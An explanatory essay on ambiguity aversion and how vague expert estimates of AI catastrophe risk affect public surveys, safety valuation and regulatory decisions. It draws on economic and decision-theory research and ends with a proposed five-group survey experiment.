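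That effect is modest compared with the 37,000-fold disagreement about the risk itself. If AI is similar, answers to a survey that gives no probability will mostly reflect how likely people think a catastrophe is, and only slightly their attitude to vagueness. These estimates also depend on how uncertain people already were, which the researchers did not control. People who had consulted more sources were less certain about the risk. Riddel infers that they took conflicting information as a sign of ambiguity, but unsure people may also look up more sources.

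### What a lower risk is worth

Regulators often express the value of safety as the *value of a statistical life*. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, showed that ambiguity aversion raises this value if people value an extra dollar more when alive than when dead.

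The condition comes from what a person gives up when they pay. Let *p* be the chance of death, *u* and *v* the person's utility if they live or die, and *u′* and *v′* the value of an extra dollar in each case. A dollar can still have value after death because the person's heirs receive it. The most the person would pay per unit of risk reduction is

(u − v) / [(1 − p)·u′ + p·v′].

The numerator is the gain from surviving, and the denominator is what a dollar is worth on average. If *u′* is larger than *v′*, a higher *p* makes the denominator smaller. Money matters less to someone who is less likely to be alive to spend it, so they will pay more for safety. Economists call this the *dead anyway effect*.

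Ambiguity aversion works similarly. In the smooth model, a person gives extra weight to the worse estimates, as if *p* were higher. If estimates of 1% and 19% are equally credible and φ(x) = −exp(−5x), as before, the person values a small, equal reduction in both estimates as if *p* were about 13.8% instead of 10%. If money is worth nothing to them after death, they will pay about 4% more than an ambiguity-neutral person would.

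The effect almost disappears for the small risks that environmental regulators usually handle. If ambiguity aversion makes a person treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death as 2 in 10,000, the person pays 0.01% more. Treich's numerical example also suggests that ambiguity aversion can't justify the large premium that environmental policy seems to place on ambiguous risks.

The condition that an extra dollar matters more during life than after death can also fail. A parent without life insurance may think the dollar would matter more to the family after the parent's death, and ambiguity aversion then makes the parent pay less to reduce the risk. Human extinction would leave no heirs, so the condition is easier to meet for extinction risk from AI than for ordinary deadly risks.

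The result changes if a safety measure reduces risk more when the danger is high. Suppose a measure halves the risk of AI catastrophe whichever experts are right, from 1% to 0.5% or from 19% to 9.5%. The average risk falls by five percentage points. In the smooth model, the ambiguity-averse person's matching probability falls by 6.5 points, from about 12.0% to 5.5%, so they value the measure almost 30% more than an ambiguity-neutral person does.

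An ambiguity-averse person would also pay for research that only narrows the range. With a weight of 0.6 on the worst case, narrowing "1% to 19%" to "5% to 15%" lowers the matching probability from 11.8% to 11.0%, although the average stays at 10%. The person would value this as much as cutting a known risk by 0.8 percentage points.

*Scientific ambiguity and climate policy* (Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal, 2013) applied the smooth model to a model of the climate and the economy. Greater ambiguity aversion made cutting emissions more valuable, and in some plausible cases much more valuable. This fits the example of halving the risk, since emission cuts help most if the climate is highly sensitive to carbon dioxide, which is also when people would be worst off. The result describes what an ambiguity-averse planner should do and is not evidence that the public is ambiguity averse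 about the climate.

Aversion to vague odds can also favor doing less. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions*, a publisher's account of a later model, reports that aversion to ambiguity about the climate or economic damage raises the best level of emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of the cuts lowers it. The same would apply to slowing AI down, since someone who dislikes vague odds has reason to fear AI but also to be wary of a pause whose cost or effect nobody can state.

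### A shared safe

*The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) tested the prediction that vague odds make people spend more on protection. The June 2021 experiment had 1,500 participants, representative of the Spanish population in region, age, gender and education.

Participants were in groups of five, and each person had €5 in a shared safe that a thief might empty. Everyone decided privately how much to put into a common pot for better security. If the pot was large enough, the theft would fail nine times in ten, and if it was too small, the theft would succeed nine times in ten. The amount needed was either €5 or €10, with equal chances. In other versions, the researchers made the odds of theft vague by telling people that security would work "at least" eight times in ten, didn't say how likely each amount was, or did both.

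The researchers expected people who judge by the worst case to contribute more when the odds of theft were vague, for much the same reason as in the dead anyway effect. Suppose the other four have put in €8. With known odds, someone who adds €2 has a 90% chance of keeping the remaining €3, worth €2.70 on average. Someone who adds nothing has a 50% chance of keeping €5, worth €2.50. If the odds are vague and the person assumes the worst, those chances fall to 80% and 40%, and the averages to €2.40 and €2.00. The advantage of contributing doubles from €0.20 to €0.40 because money in an unprotected safe is more likely to disappear anyway.

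Ambiguity made no measurable difference in the experiment. People contributed €2.75 on average when everything was known. They contributed €0.10 less when only the odds of theft were vague, €0.02 less when only the amount needed was vague, and €0.02 more when both were. The margin of error on each difference is about €0.20, so the data rule out a change of more than about €0.30 in any version.

Each person saw only one version, as in most polls, so nobody could compare vague odds with known ones. Fox and Tversky's idea of comparative ignorance would predict the null result. The wording was also mild, since "at least eight times in ten" doesn't draw attention to the missing information. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that many people think about probabilities so roughly that a range and a single number seem alike to them.

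The result might have been different if contributions had been lower to begin with. Five people needed to give €2 each to be safe whichever amount applied, and the average was well above that. Brañas-Garza and colleagues point out that people may have contributed out of concern for the group, in which case ambiguity would have had little effect.

Some subgroups reacted to vagueness, in opposite directions. Among the 301 people who disliked risk, contributions were €0.43 higher when everything was vague than when everything was known, or €0.57 higher after adjusting for age and other traits. Only the adjusted difference is significant at the 5% level. People who disliked ambiguity in a separate test with an urn of red and green apples contributed slightly less than others overall, and the gap was wider when everything was vague. This is the opposite of the worst-case prediction, but it would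 make sense if they disliked spending money on protection that might not work. The researchers made many comparisons, so some differences may be due to chance.

### Paying for a remedy that may not work

Watanabe and Fujimi (2022), in *Ambiguity of scientific probability predictions and willingness-to-pay for climate change mitigation policies*, asked people how much they would pay for policies whose outcomes came with several different probability predictions. They fitted the smooth model to the answers and found that most people were ambiguity seeking, meaning they preferred vague odds to precise ones. This preference was stronger among university graduates and people who were older, richer or more trusting of science. People who were more ambiguity seeking also tended to support aggressive climate policies more strongly.

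This result seems to contradict the pollution study, but the vague odds in Greensboro described a danger, whereas those in the climate survey described how well a policy would work. A person who leaned towards the most hopeful prediction would therefore want the policy more. The French insurance buyers who found the lowest estimate most credible may have reasoned similarly. Watanabe and Fujimi also warn that researchers who ignore ambiguity can underestimate what people would pay.

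*Ambiguity Attitudes and Willingness to Pay for Climate Mitigation* (2025) notes that most work on climate ambiguity has been theoretical and that few researchers have measured how people react. It finds that ambiguity may lower the amount of climate protection people prefer, although theorists have argued that ambiguity-averse people should want more. Policymakers may differ from the public. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants in the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris were ambiguity averse on average.

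Asking people whether they would accept a danger from AI may therefore give different results from asking whether they would support a safeguard, even if the probabilities are identical. Suppose a survey says that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a treaty would cut that chance by "between one and nine points". If people respond as Watanabe and Fujimi's respondents did, the vagueness will make the treaty more popular. If the survey instead says that the chance of catastrophe is "between 1% and 19%", the vagueness is more likely to make people refuse the AI. A researcher who used answers about the treaty to correct answers about accepting the AI could adjust them in the wrong direction.

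### From pollution and climate to AI

The order effect and the return to one's own opinion should apply fairly well to AI, because they come from the way people read conflicting reports, not from anything specific to chemicals or carbon dioxide. The size of the ambiguity premium is less likely to carry over, because AI catastrophe differs from these hazards in ways that could change it.

Climate scientists' ranges rest on physical models and measurements. *Climate sensitivity* is the long-run warming that would follow if the concentration of carbon in the atmosphere doubled. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put its likely range at 2.0–4.5°C in 2007 and 1.5–4.5°C in 2013. The panel defines "likely" numerically, so a survey could tell respondents what the ends of the range mean. The 2013 range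 matched the one scientists gave in 1979, and the panel narrowed it to 2.5–4.0°C only in 2021. If narrowing the range took about four decades for a physical system, AI researchers, who have no comparable physical model, shouldn't expect their disagreement to end soon. Evidence about how people treat a scientific range applies to AI only to the extent that respondents think the AI range is equally well founded, and many would have good reason not to.

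AI catastrophe could also be final. Viscusi and colleagues point out that people who face the same choice repeatedly should sometimes prefer vague odds, because they can learn from the outcomes. A gambler can try a slot machine with unknown odds and keep playing only if it pays, and a town can approve a few waste shipments and stop if something goes wrong. This reason for preferring vague odds doesn't apply to extinction unless people can learn about the danger while they can still stop. Some climate damage is also practically permanent, since a collapsed ice sheet would not recover for millennia, but most people would survive it and could change policy afterwards.

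Individuals also have more control over local hazards. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* asked about the weedkiller atrazine in drinking water, which a household that dislikes vague odds can avoid by buying different water. The people in Greensboro were choosing where to live, and both areas were safer than home. Nobody can move away from a worldwide catastrophe, and a person who rejects the AI gamble because its odds are vague has to turn down the benefit for everyone.

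The largest difference between the AI gamble and most environmental surveys is that the gamble offers a benefit for accepting a new danger, while the surveys ask people to pay to reduce a danger they already face. In the nuclear-waste survey, people did receive something for accepting a new danger, but it was money, and some may have resented bearing the risk of the whole country's waste. The AI gamble might offer cures for diseases or much faster economic growth, and the respondent's own family would share in both the gains and the danger.

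The benefits of AI are also uncertain. If a survey gives the danger as "between 1% and 19%" but presents the cure as certain, a respondent's ambiguity aversion can only affect how they judge the danger. In reality, they would have reason to doubt the cure too, and might refuse a gamble they accepted in the survey.

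## Whether a public decision should use people's dislike of unknown odds

In the earlier example, someone who would accept a known risk of up to 11% may still refuse "between 1% and 19%", because they dislike that range, which averages 10%, as much as a known risk of 11.8%. A regulator should record a refusal if the extra 1.8 points reflect a preference that deserves respect, like a taste for quiet streets. If the points are an error, the regulator should compare 10% with 11% and record an acceptance. Researchers can also report the 11% and the 1.8 points separately, so that whoever makes the decision has to choose between these views and defend the choice.

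Economics offers limited ready-made advice on this question. According to *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty*, researchers have generally assumed that a planner knows enough to work out the best action, although the consequences of decisions are often highly uncertain.

### Respecting it as a preference

In spring 2009, the British government had to decide how to prepare for a new strain of swine flu. It could spend £1.2 billion, about 1% of that year's health budget, on antiviral drugs and vaccine for the whole population, or buy much smaller stocks. Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018) open *Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty* with this case. They argue that unknown odds burden the people who face them by making their prospects worth less, and that a government may pay something to lift that burden.

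Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, illustrates the theory with a patient, Ann, who will go blind without treatment. Her lifetime well-being would be 50 if blind and 80 if cured. A familiar treatment works half the time, so it is worth 65 on average. Nobody knows the odds for a new treatment. A doctor who puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case and 0.4 on the best would value it at 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62. That doctor could choose the familiar treatment even if a side effect lowered Ann's well-being by two points.

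Rowe and Voorhoeve claim only that this caution is permissible. They assume that ambiguity aversion is rational, relying on decision theorists who defend it, so their case won't persuade anyone who thinks ambiguity aversion is a mistake.

Rowe and Voorhoeve's theory also considers whether people's outcomes are linked. Suppose a second patient, Bea, has the same illness. If a new treatment will cure both women or neither, the doctor doesn't know how many will go blind. If the treatment is certain to cure exactly one of them, each woman still faces unknown odds, but the total is known. Rowe and Voorhoeve count not knowing the total as a further disadvantage. The risk of human extinction resembles the treatment that cures both or neither, so this disadvantage applies in full.

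However, disliking ambiguity about total losses can conflict with fairness. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner who has enough resources to protect two of three buildings from an earthquake. If the planner fully protects two, exactly one collapses. If the planner gives each building two thirds of full protection, each has a one-in-three chance of collapsing. One building still collapses on average, but nobody knows how the collapses are linked, so the chance that all three collapse could be anything from zero to one in three. Blanchet and colleagues prove that in this kind of problem, more equal protection always brings more ambiguity about the total loss. A planner who dislikes that ambiguity therefore has a reason to leave one building unprotected. The conflict doesn't arise for extinction, because nobody can be protected from it separately,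 but it could for smaller AI disasters, such as attacks on several regions' power grids.

Jabarian objects that avoiding unknown odds can lead a doctor to choose the worse treatment. Suppose a doctor draws two balls, choosing an urn for each draw and putting the ball back each time, and Ann is cured if the balls have the same colour. If both come from an urn that is half red and half black, her chance is 50%. If both come from an urn with an unknown share *p* of red balls and the rest black, her chance is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 58% if 70 balls in 100 are red and never less than 50%. Drawing twice from the unknown urn is therefore at least as good whatever it contains, yet a doctor who avoids unknown odds at each draw will use the known urn both times.

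This objection applies only to a doctor who judges each draw separately. A doctor who applied the worst-case weight to the whole treatment would find a worst case of 50% and a best case of 100%, and would choose the unknown urn.

Jabarian's other objection, that it is at least questionable for a planner to impose one attitude on a whole society, is harder to answer. If Ann would rather take a treatment with unknown odds, the doctor has no good reason to impose caution on her. In the chip experiment, most participants slightly preferred the loss with vague odds when it was unlikely, and a regulator who respects preferences must respect theirs too. One could compromise by assuming that everyone is mildly averse to unknown odds, but the experiments disagree about whether the typical person is averse at all when the chance of loss is small.

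### Removing it as an error

Arguments that ambiguity aversion is irrational, such as the one about plans people can't keep, concern the ambiguity-averse person. In *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, Bradley (2022) gives a reason that concerns the regulator.

An impartial observer cares about two people, Jocelyn and Kit, and is comparing two urns of black and white balls. One is known to be half black, and the other has an unknown mix. Jocelyn wins a prize if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is black, and Kit wins the same prize if it is white. Exactly one of them wins with either urn, and an impartial observer doesn't mind which person it is, so the observer should consider the urns equally good. But if Jocelyn and Kit both dislike unknown odds, both prefer the known urn, and an observer who cares about what is good for them should prefer it too, which contradicts considering the urns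 equally good.

Bradley proves that this problem is general. Suppose the observer is impartial, never ranks one option below another if the first option's results are at least as good whatever happens, and respects unanimous judgements where equality isn't at stake. Then unknown odds can't make an option worse for any individual or for society. This includes gambles in which everyone shares one fate, as in the AI gamble, because the observer's ranking of those gambles must follow what is good for the individuals, which unknown odds don't affect.

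Anyone who wants to keep the caution has to drop one of the requirements. The obvious one to drop is respect for unanimity in cases like Jocelyn and Kit's, where the uncertainty about each person cancels out for the pair. Rowe and Voorhoeve had already criticised a stronger form of the requirement on these grounds. Bradley replies that overruling both people is hard to justify unless the harm they suffer from unknown odds has no moral importance.

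That reply is strong, but a regulator could still avoid its conclusion in the case of AI. No one's gain in the AI gamble comes from someone else's loss, so gains and losses don't cancel out. A regulator could set aside a shared dislike of unknown odds when the total is known and still follow it when everyone lives or dies together. This position is consistent with Bradley's other requirements. The proof therefore shows what a regulator must give up to respect the dislike, but not that the dislike is an error.

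Bradley also suggests that a regulator who ignores people's dislike of unknown odds can still account for the harm uncertainty does by treating it as a loss of well-being. People who spend years not knowing whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 19% may be worse off even if nothing happens. The regulator would count their worry as a harm in itself and leave the probability at 10%.

### Reporting it separately

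If researchers report thresholds, ambiguity premiums and expert estimates separately, a decision-maker can see how much the choice between the two views matters. In the earlier example, 60% of people would accept a known 1% risk and 20% would accept a known 20% risk. If experts' estimates run from 1% to 20%, then 20% of the public would accept the gamble at any estimate in that range, and 40% would refuse it at any of them. The other 40% would accept at some estimates and refuse at others, so only their answers depend on how they, or the regulator, treat ambiguity.

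In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) build a principle on this distinction. Economists usually require a planner to follow any preference that everyone shares. Their principle applies this requirement only to preferences that hold up despite the vagueness of people's beliefs. In the example, it would not settle the decision, because 20% of people firmly accept and 40% firmly refuse, but it would stop a regulator from counting the undecided 40% on either side.

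The regulator's own attitude to expert disagreement is a separate matter. Mudekereza (2025) begins *Robust Social Planning* by asking how a policymaker should regulate AI when some experts expect great benefits and others fear extinction. The paper models a planner who suspects that people's beliefs are wrong, wants a policy that will hold up anyway, and may use any mixture of those beliefs. Mudekereza proves that a planner who adds up people's welfare in the usual way will adopt one individual's belief and disregard the rest. If two experts put the risk at 1% and 19%, this planner will act on one of those figures, never on 10%. This follows from the assumption that such a planner regards a mixture as a statistical artefact with less evidence behind it than either of its components.

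Averaging becomes possible again only if people's tastes differ, at least some people share a belief, and each person considers a regular cluster of possibilities around a central one. An expert who insists on exactly 1% and one who insists on exactly 19% have no belief in common. Even when averaging is possible, the planner favors confident people by giving more weight to those who consider fewer possibilities. The students in Paris seemed to do the same when they sided with the expert who said 0%.

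Mudekereza shows that a cautious planner's "best estimate" may be the belief of a single expert, so researchers should report the distribution of expert estimates as well as an average. The result depends on one form of caution about error, so it doesn't show that averaging expert estimates is wrong. Mudekereza also lets the planner and the public follow different decision rules, citing the economist Peter Diamond's argument that one rule may not suit both. A survey that mixes the public's caution into its estimate of tolerance makes it hard to tell the two apart.

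The weakness of separate reporting is that decision-makers could read that the public's premium is 1.8 points and ignore it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice for everyone, and think these people's public lives suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Such leaders have made few commitments that would stop them from ignoring the premium. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that none of 12 AI companies' safety frameworks stated a numerical tolerance combining the probability of harm with its severity, though a few put figures on severity alone.

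### Counting the caution twice

A regulator who respects the public's caution can easily add it to a safety margin that already does the same job. Take again the person with a known-risk threshold of 11% and a worst-case weight of 0.6. For a range that runs nine points either side of its average, the ambiguity premium is 1.8 points, so the highest average they would accept is 9.2%. (The range is then 0.2% to 18.2%, and 0.6 × 18.2% + 0.4 × 0.2% = 11%.)

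Suppose researchers report 9.2% as the public's tolerance, and the experts' range is 4% to 10%. Regulators often compare a limit with the upper bound of the risk, to be safe.

| What the regulator compares | Whose caution it includes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 7% with the 9.2% limit | the person's | accept |
| Upper bound of 10% with the 11% threshold | the regulator's | accept |
| Upper bound of 10% with the 9.2% limit | both | refuse |

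The person would accept this gamble comfortably, because "4% to 10%" feels to them the same as a known 7.6%. The refusal comes entirely from adding two safety margins for the same uncertainty. If the experts had also rounded their estimates up to be safe, that would add a third margin.

The 9.2% is also misleading because it applies only to a range 18 points wide. For a range of 4% to 10%, the premium is 0.6 points, so the highest average the person would accept is 10.4%. Their known-risk threshold is 11% in both cases. A regulator may still want to use the upper bound of the range, for instance because the experts have underestimated such dangers before, but should then compare it with 11%.

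### When refusing AI is also uncertain

The premium matters only if the threshold is close to the experts' estimates, and thresholds from economic models vary widely. Growiec and Prettner ask how large a chance of immediate extinction a planner who maximises human welfare would accept in return for an AI-run economy that grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. At the threshold, welfare with AI multiplied by the chance of survival equals welfare without AI.

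The answer depends mostly on *risk aversion*, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Welfare can grow without limit if risk aversion is 1 or below, but above 1 welfare has a ceiling, and even unlimited growth in consumption can't make up for much extinction risk.

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of extinction | The same, if today's consumption is 100 times subsistence |
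|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The middle column gives Growiec and Prettner's results. (The third figure is 0.0028% in their text, but their table lists it as the proportion 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) They prefer values above 1 and conclude that a planner would accept almost no risk.

The acceptable risks are also tiny because of how the model is scaled. It treats life as worthless at a subsistence level of consumption, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With risk aversion of 2, they already have more than 99.99% of the highest possible welfare, so growth can add almost nothing. The right-hand column applies the same formula with a ratio of 100, which is more plausible if subsistence costs a few hundred dollars a year. The acceptable risk is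 then about 20 times higher at a risk aversion of 1.5 and almost 500 times higher at 2.

Attitudes to ambiguity matter little compared with differences this large in the risk limit. If experts put the risk between 1% and 19%, a planner with a limit of 0.28% refuses even on the lowest estimate, and one with a limit of 45% accepts even on the highest. A planner with a limit of 6.2% refuses unless the weight on the highest estimate is below about 0.29, which would mean a strong liking for vague odds.

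The harm from refusing AI is also uncertain, because nobody knows which diseases would remain uncured or whether AI would have helped to stop a pandemic or a war. Growiec and Prettner assume that the path without AI carries no risk of extinction. Most survey questions similarly describe the danger of accepting AI and present refusal as safe.

Someone with an 11% threshold considers refusing AI as good as accepting it with a known 11% risk. But the value of refusing may itself be uncertain. For example, refusing might be as good as accepting a 2% risk if AI's benefits turn out to be modest, and as bad as accepting a 20% risk if they turn out to be enormous. If this person gives the worst case a weight of 0.6, refusing feels as bad as accepting a known 12.8% risk (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2%).

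| How bad refusing is, as an equivalent known AI risk | How bad refusing feels | How bad accepting "1% to 19%" feels | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 11% | 11.0% | 11.8% | refuse |
| between 8% and 14% | 11.6% | 11.8% | refuse |
| between 2% and 20% | 12.8% | 11.8% | accept |

In the last row, both ranges are 18 points wide, so both options carry a premium of 1.8 points. The premiums cancel, and the person chooses as if comparing 10% with 11%. If refusing were more uncertain than accepting, dislike of vague odds would make people more inclined to accept AI. Similarly, in the climate models, ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions lowers the best level of cuts.

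Even if the risks of developing AI and of pausing it have equal ranges, they may not deserve equal treatment. A country that pauses AI development can resume it after learning more, while nobody can reverse extinction. But delay is also irreversible for people who die of a disease that AI would have cured. A survey can't settle this, but one that describes the danger of AI as unknown should also describe what people would lose without AI as unknown.

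### An experiment to choose between descriptions

Researchers could test the competing descriptions by randomly assigning people to five groups. Everyone would read the same account of the benefit and the catastrophe and say whether they would accept the gamble.

| Group | Description of the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Number | exactly 10% |
| Range | all the experts agree that it is between 1% and 19% |
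| Conflict | half the experts say exactly 1%, half say exactly 19%, in random order |
| Unknown | nobody knows how likely it is |
| Number and matching | exactly 10%, followed by a matching question |

After answering, the last group would make a series of choices to find which known chance they consider as bad as "between 1% and 19%". They would make choices rather than name a number so that they don't just give the midpoint. They would also state the highest known risk they would accept. From these two figures, researchers could predict whether each person would accept the range, then compare the predicted share with the share of the range group who accepted it.

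A pilot should find a benefit for which about half of people accept the known 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 1,600 people:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

That makes 8,000 people in total, several times the size of an ordinary poll. The number group and the matching group answer the same first question, so researchers can combine them. This lowers the smallest detectable difference between the number and any other description to about 4.3 points. But researchers need about 2,200 people per group if they tighten the significance level to allow for the design's four or more comparisons (the number with each of the other three descriptions, and the range with the conflict).

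A five-point difference is also fairly large. With the acceptance rates in the earlier example, it corresponds to an ambiguity premium of about 3.3 points, so the experiment would often miss a premium of 1.8 points.

Each result would favour a different way of asking:

| Result | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| The number, range, conflict and unknown groups accept at nearly the same rate | One number, because the other descriptions add complications without changing the answers |
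| The range group accepts less often than the number group, by about as much as the matching group's answers predict | One number with a matching question, because researchers can report the caution separately |
| The range group accepts less often, but the matching group's answers predict a different gap | A range, because researchers can't work out the reaction to vagueness from other answers |
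| The conflict group's rate differs from the range group's | Expert conflict, because a range can't stand in for a dispute |
| The unknown group's rate differs from the number group's, even among people whose own estimate is near 10% | Unknown probability, because telling people that nobody knows has an effect of its own |

"Nearly the same rate" should mean that the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. With 1,600 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the real difference could be three points even if the measured difference were zero.

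Because of comparative ignorance, the matching group's answers may well predict a larger gap than the range group shows. Researchers would then have to decide which group's answers to treat as public opinion. The range group's answers are closer to what an ordinary poll would find, while the matching group's answers come from people who have compared vague odds with precise ones.

The comparison in the last row is the weakest, because researchers can't assign people's own estimates at random. Everyone should also answer the two follow-up questions, about the chance they had in mind and the chance they believe is correct.

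To learn whether a regulator should respect or ignore the dislike of vague odds, which none of these results would show, the researchers could add a final step for the matching group. People who gave a premium would read a short case for averaging the estimates and a short case for caution, in random order, and could then change their answers. Recording the answers before and after would show how many people changed their minds, which the 1974 study could not. If most people dropped their premium, a regulator would have good grounds for ignoring it. If most kept it, a regulator who compared the plain average with their threshold would be overruling a judgement that people had kept after reading the case against it.
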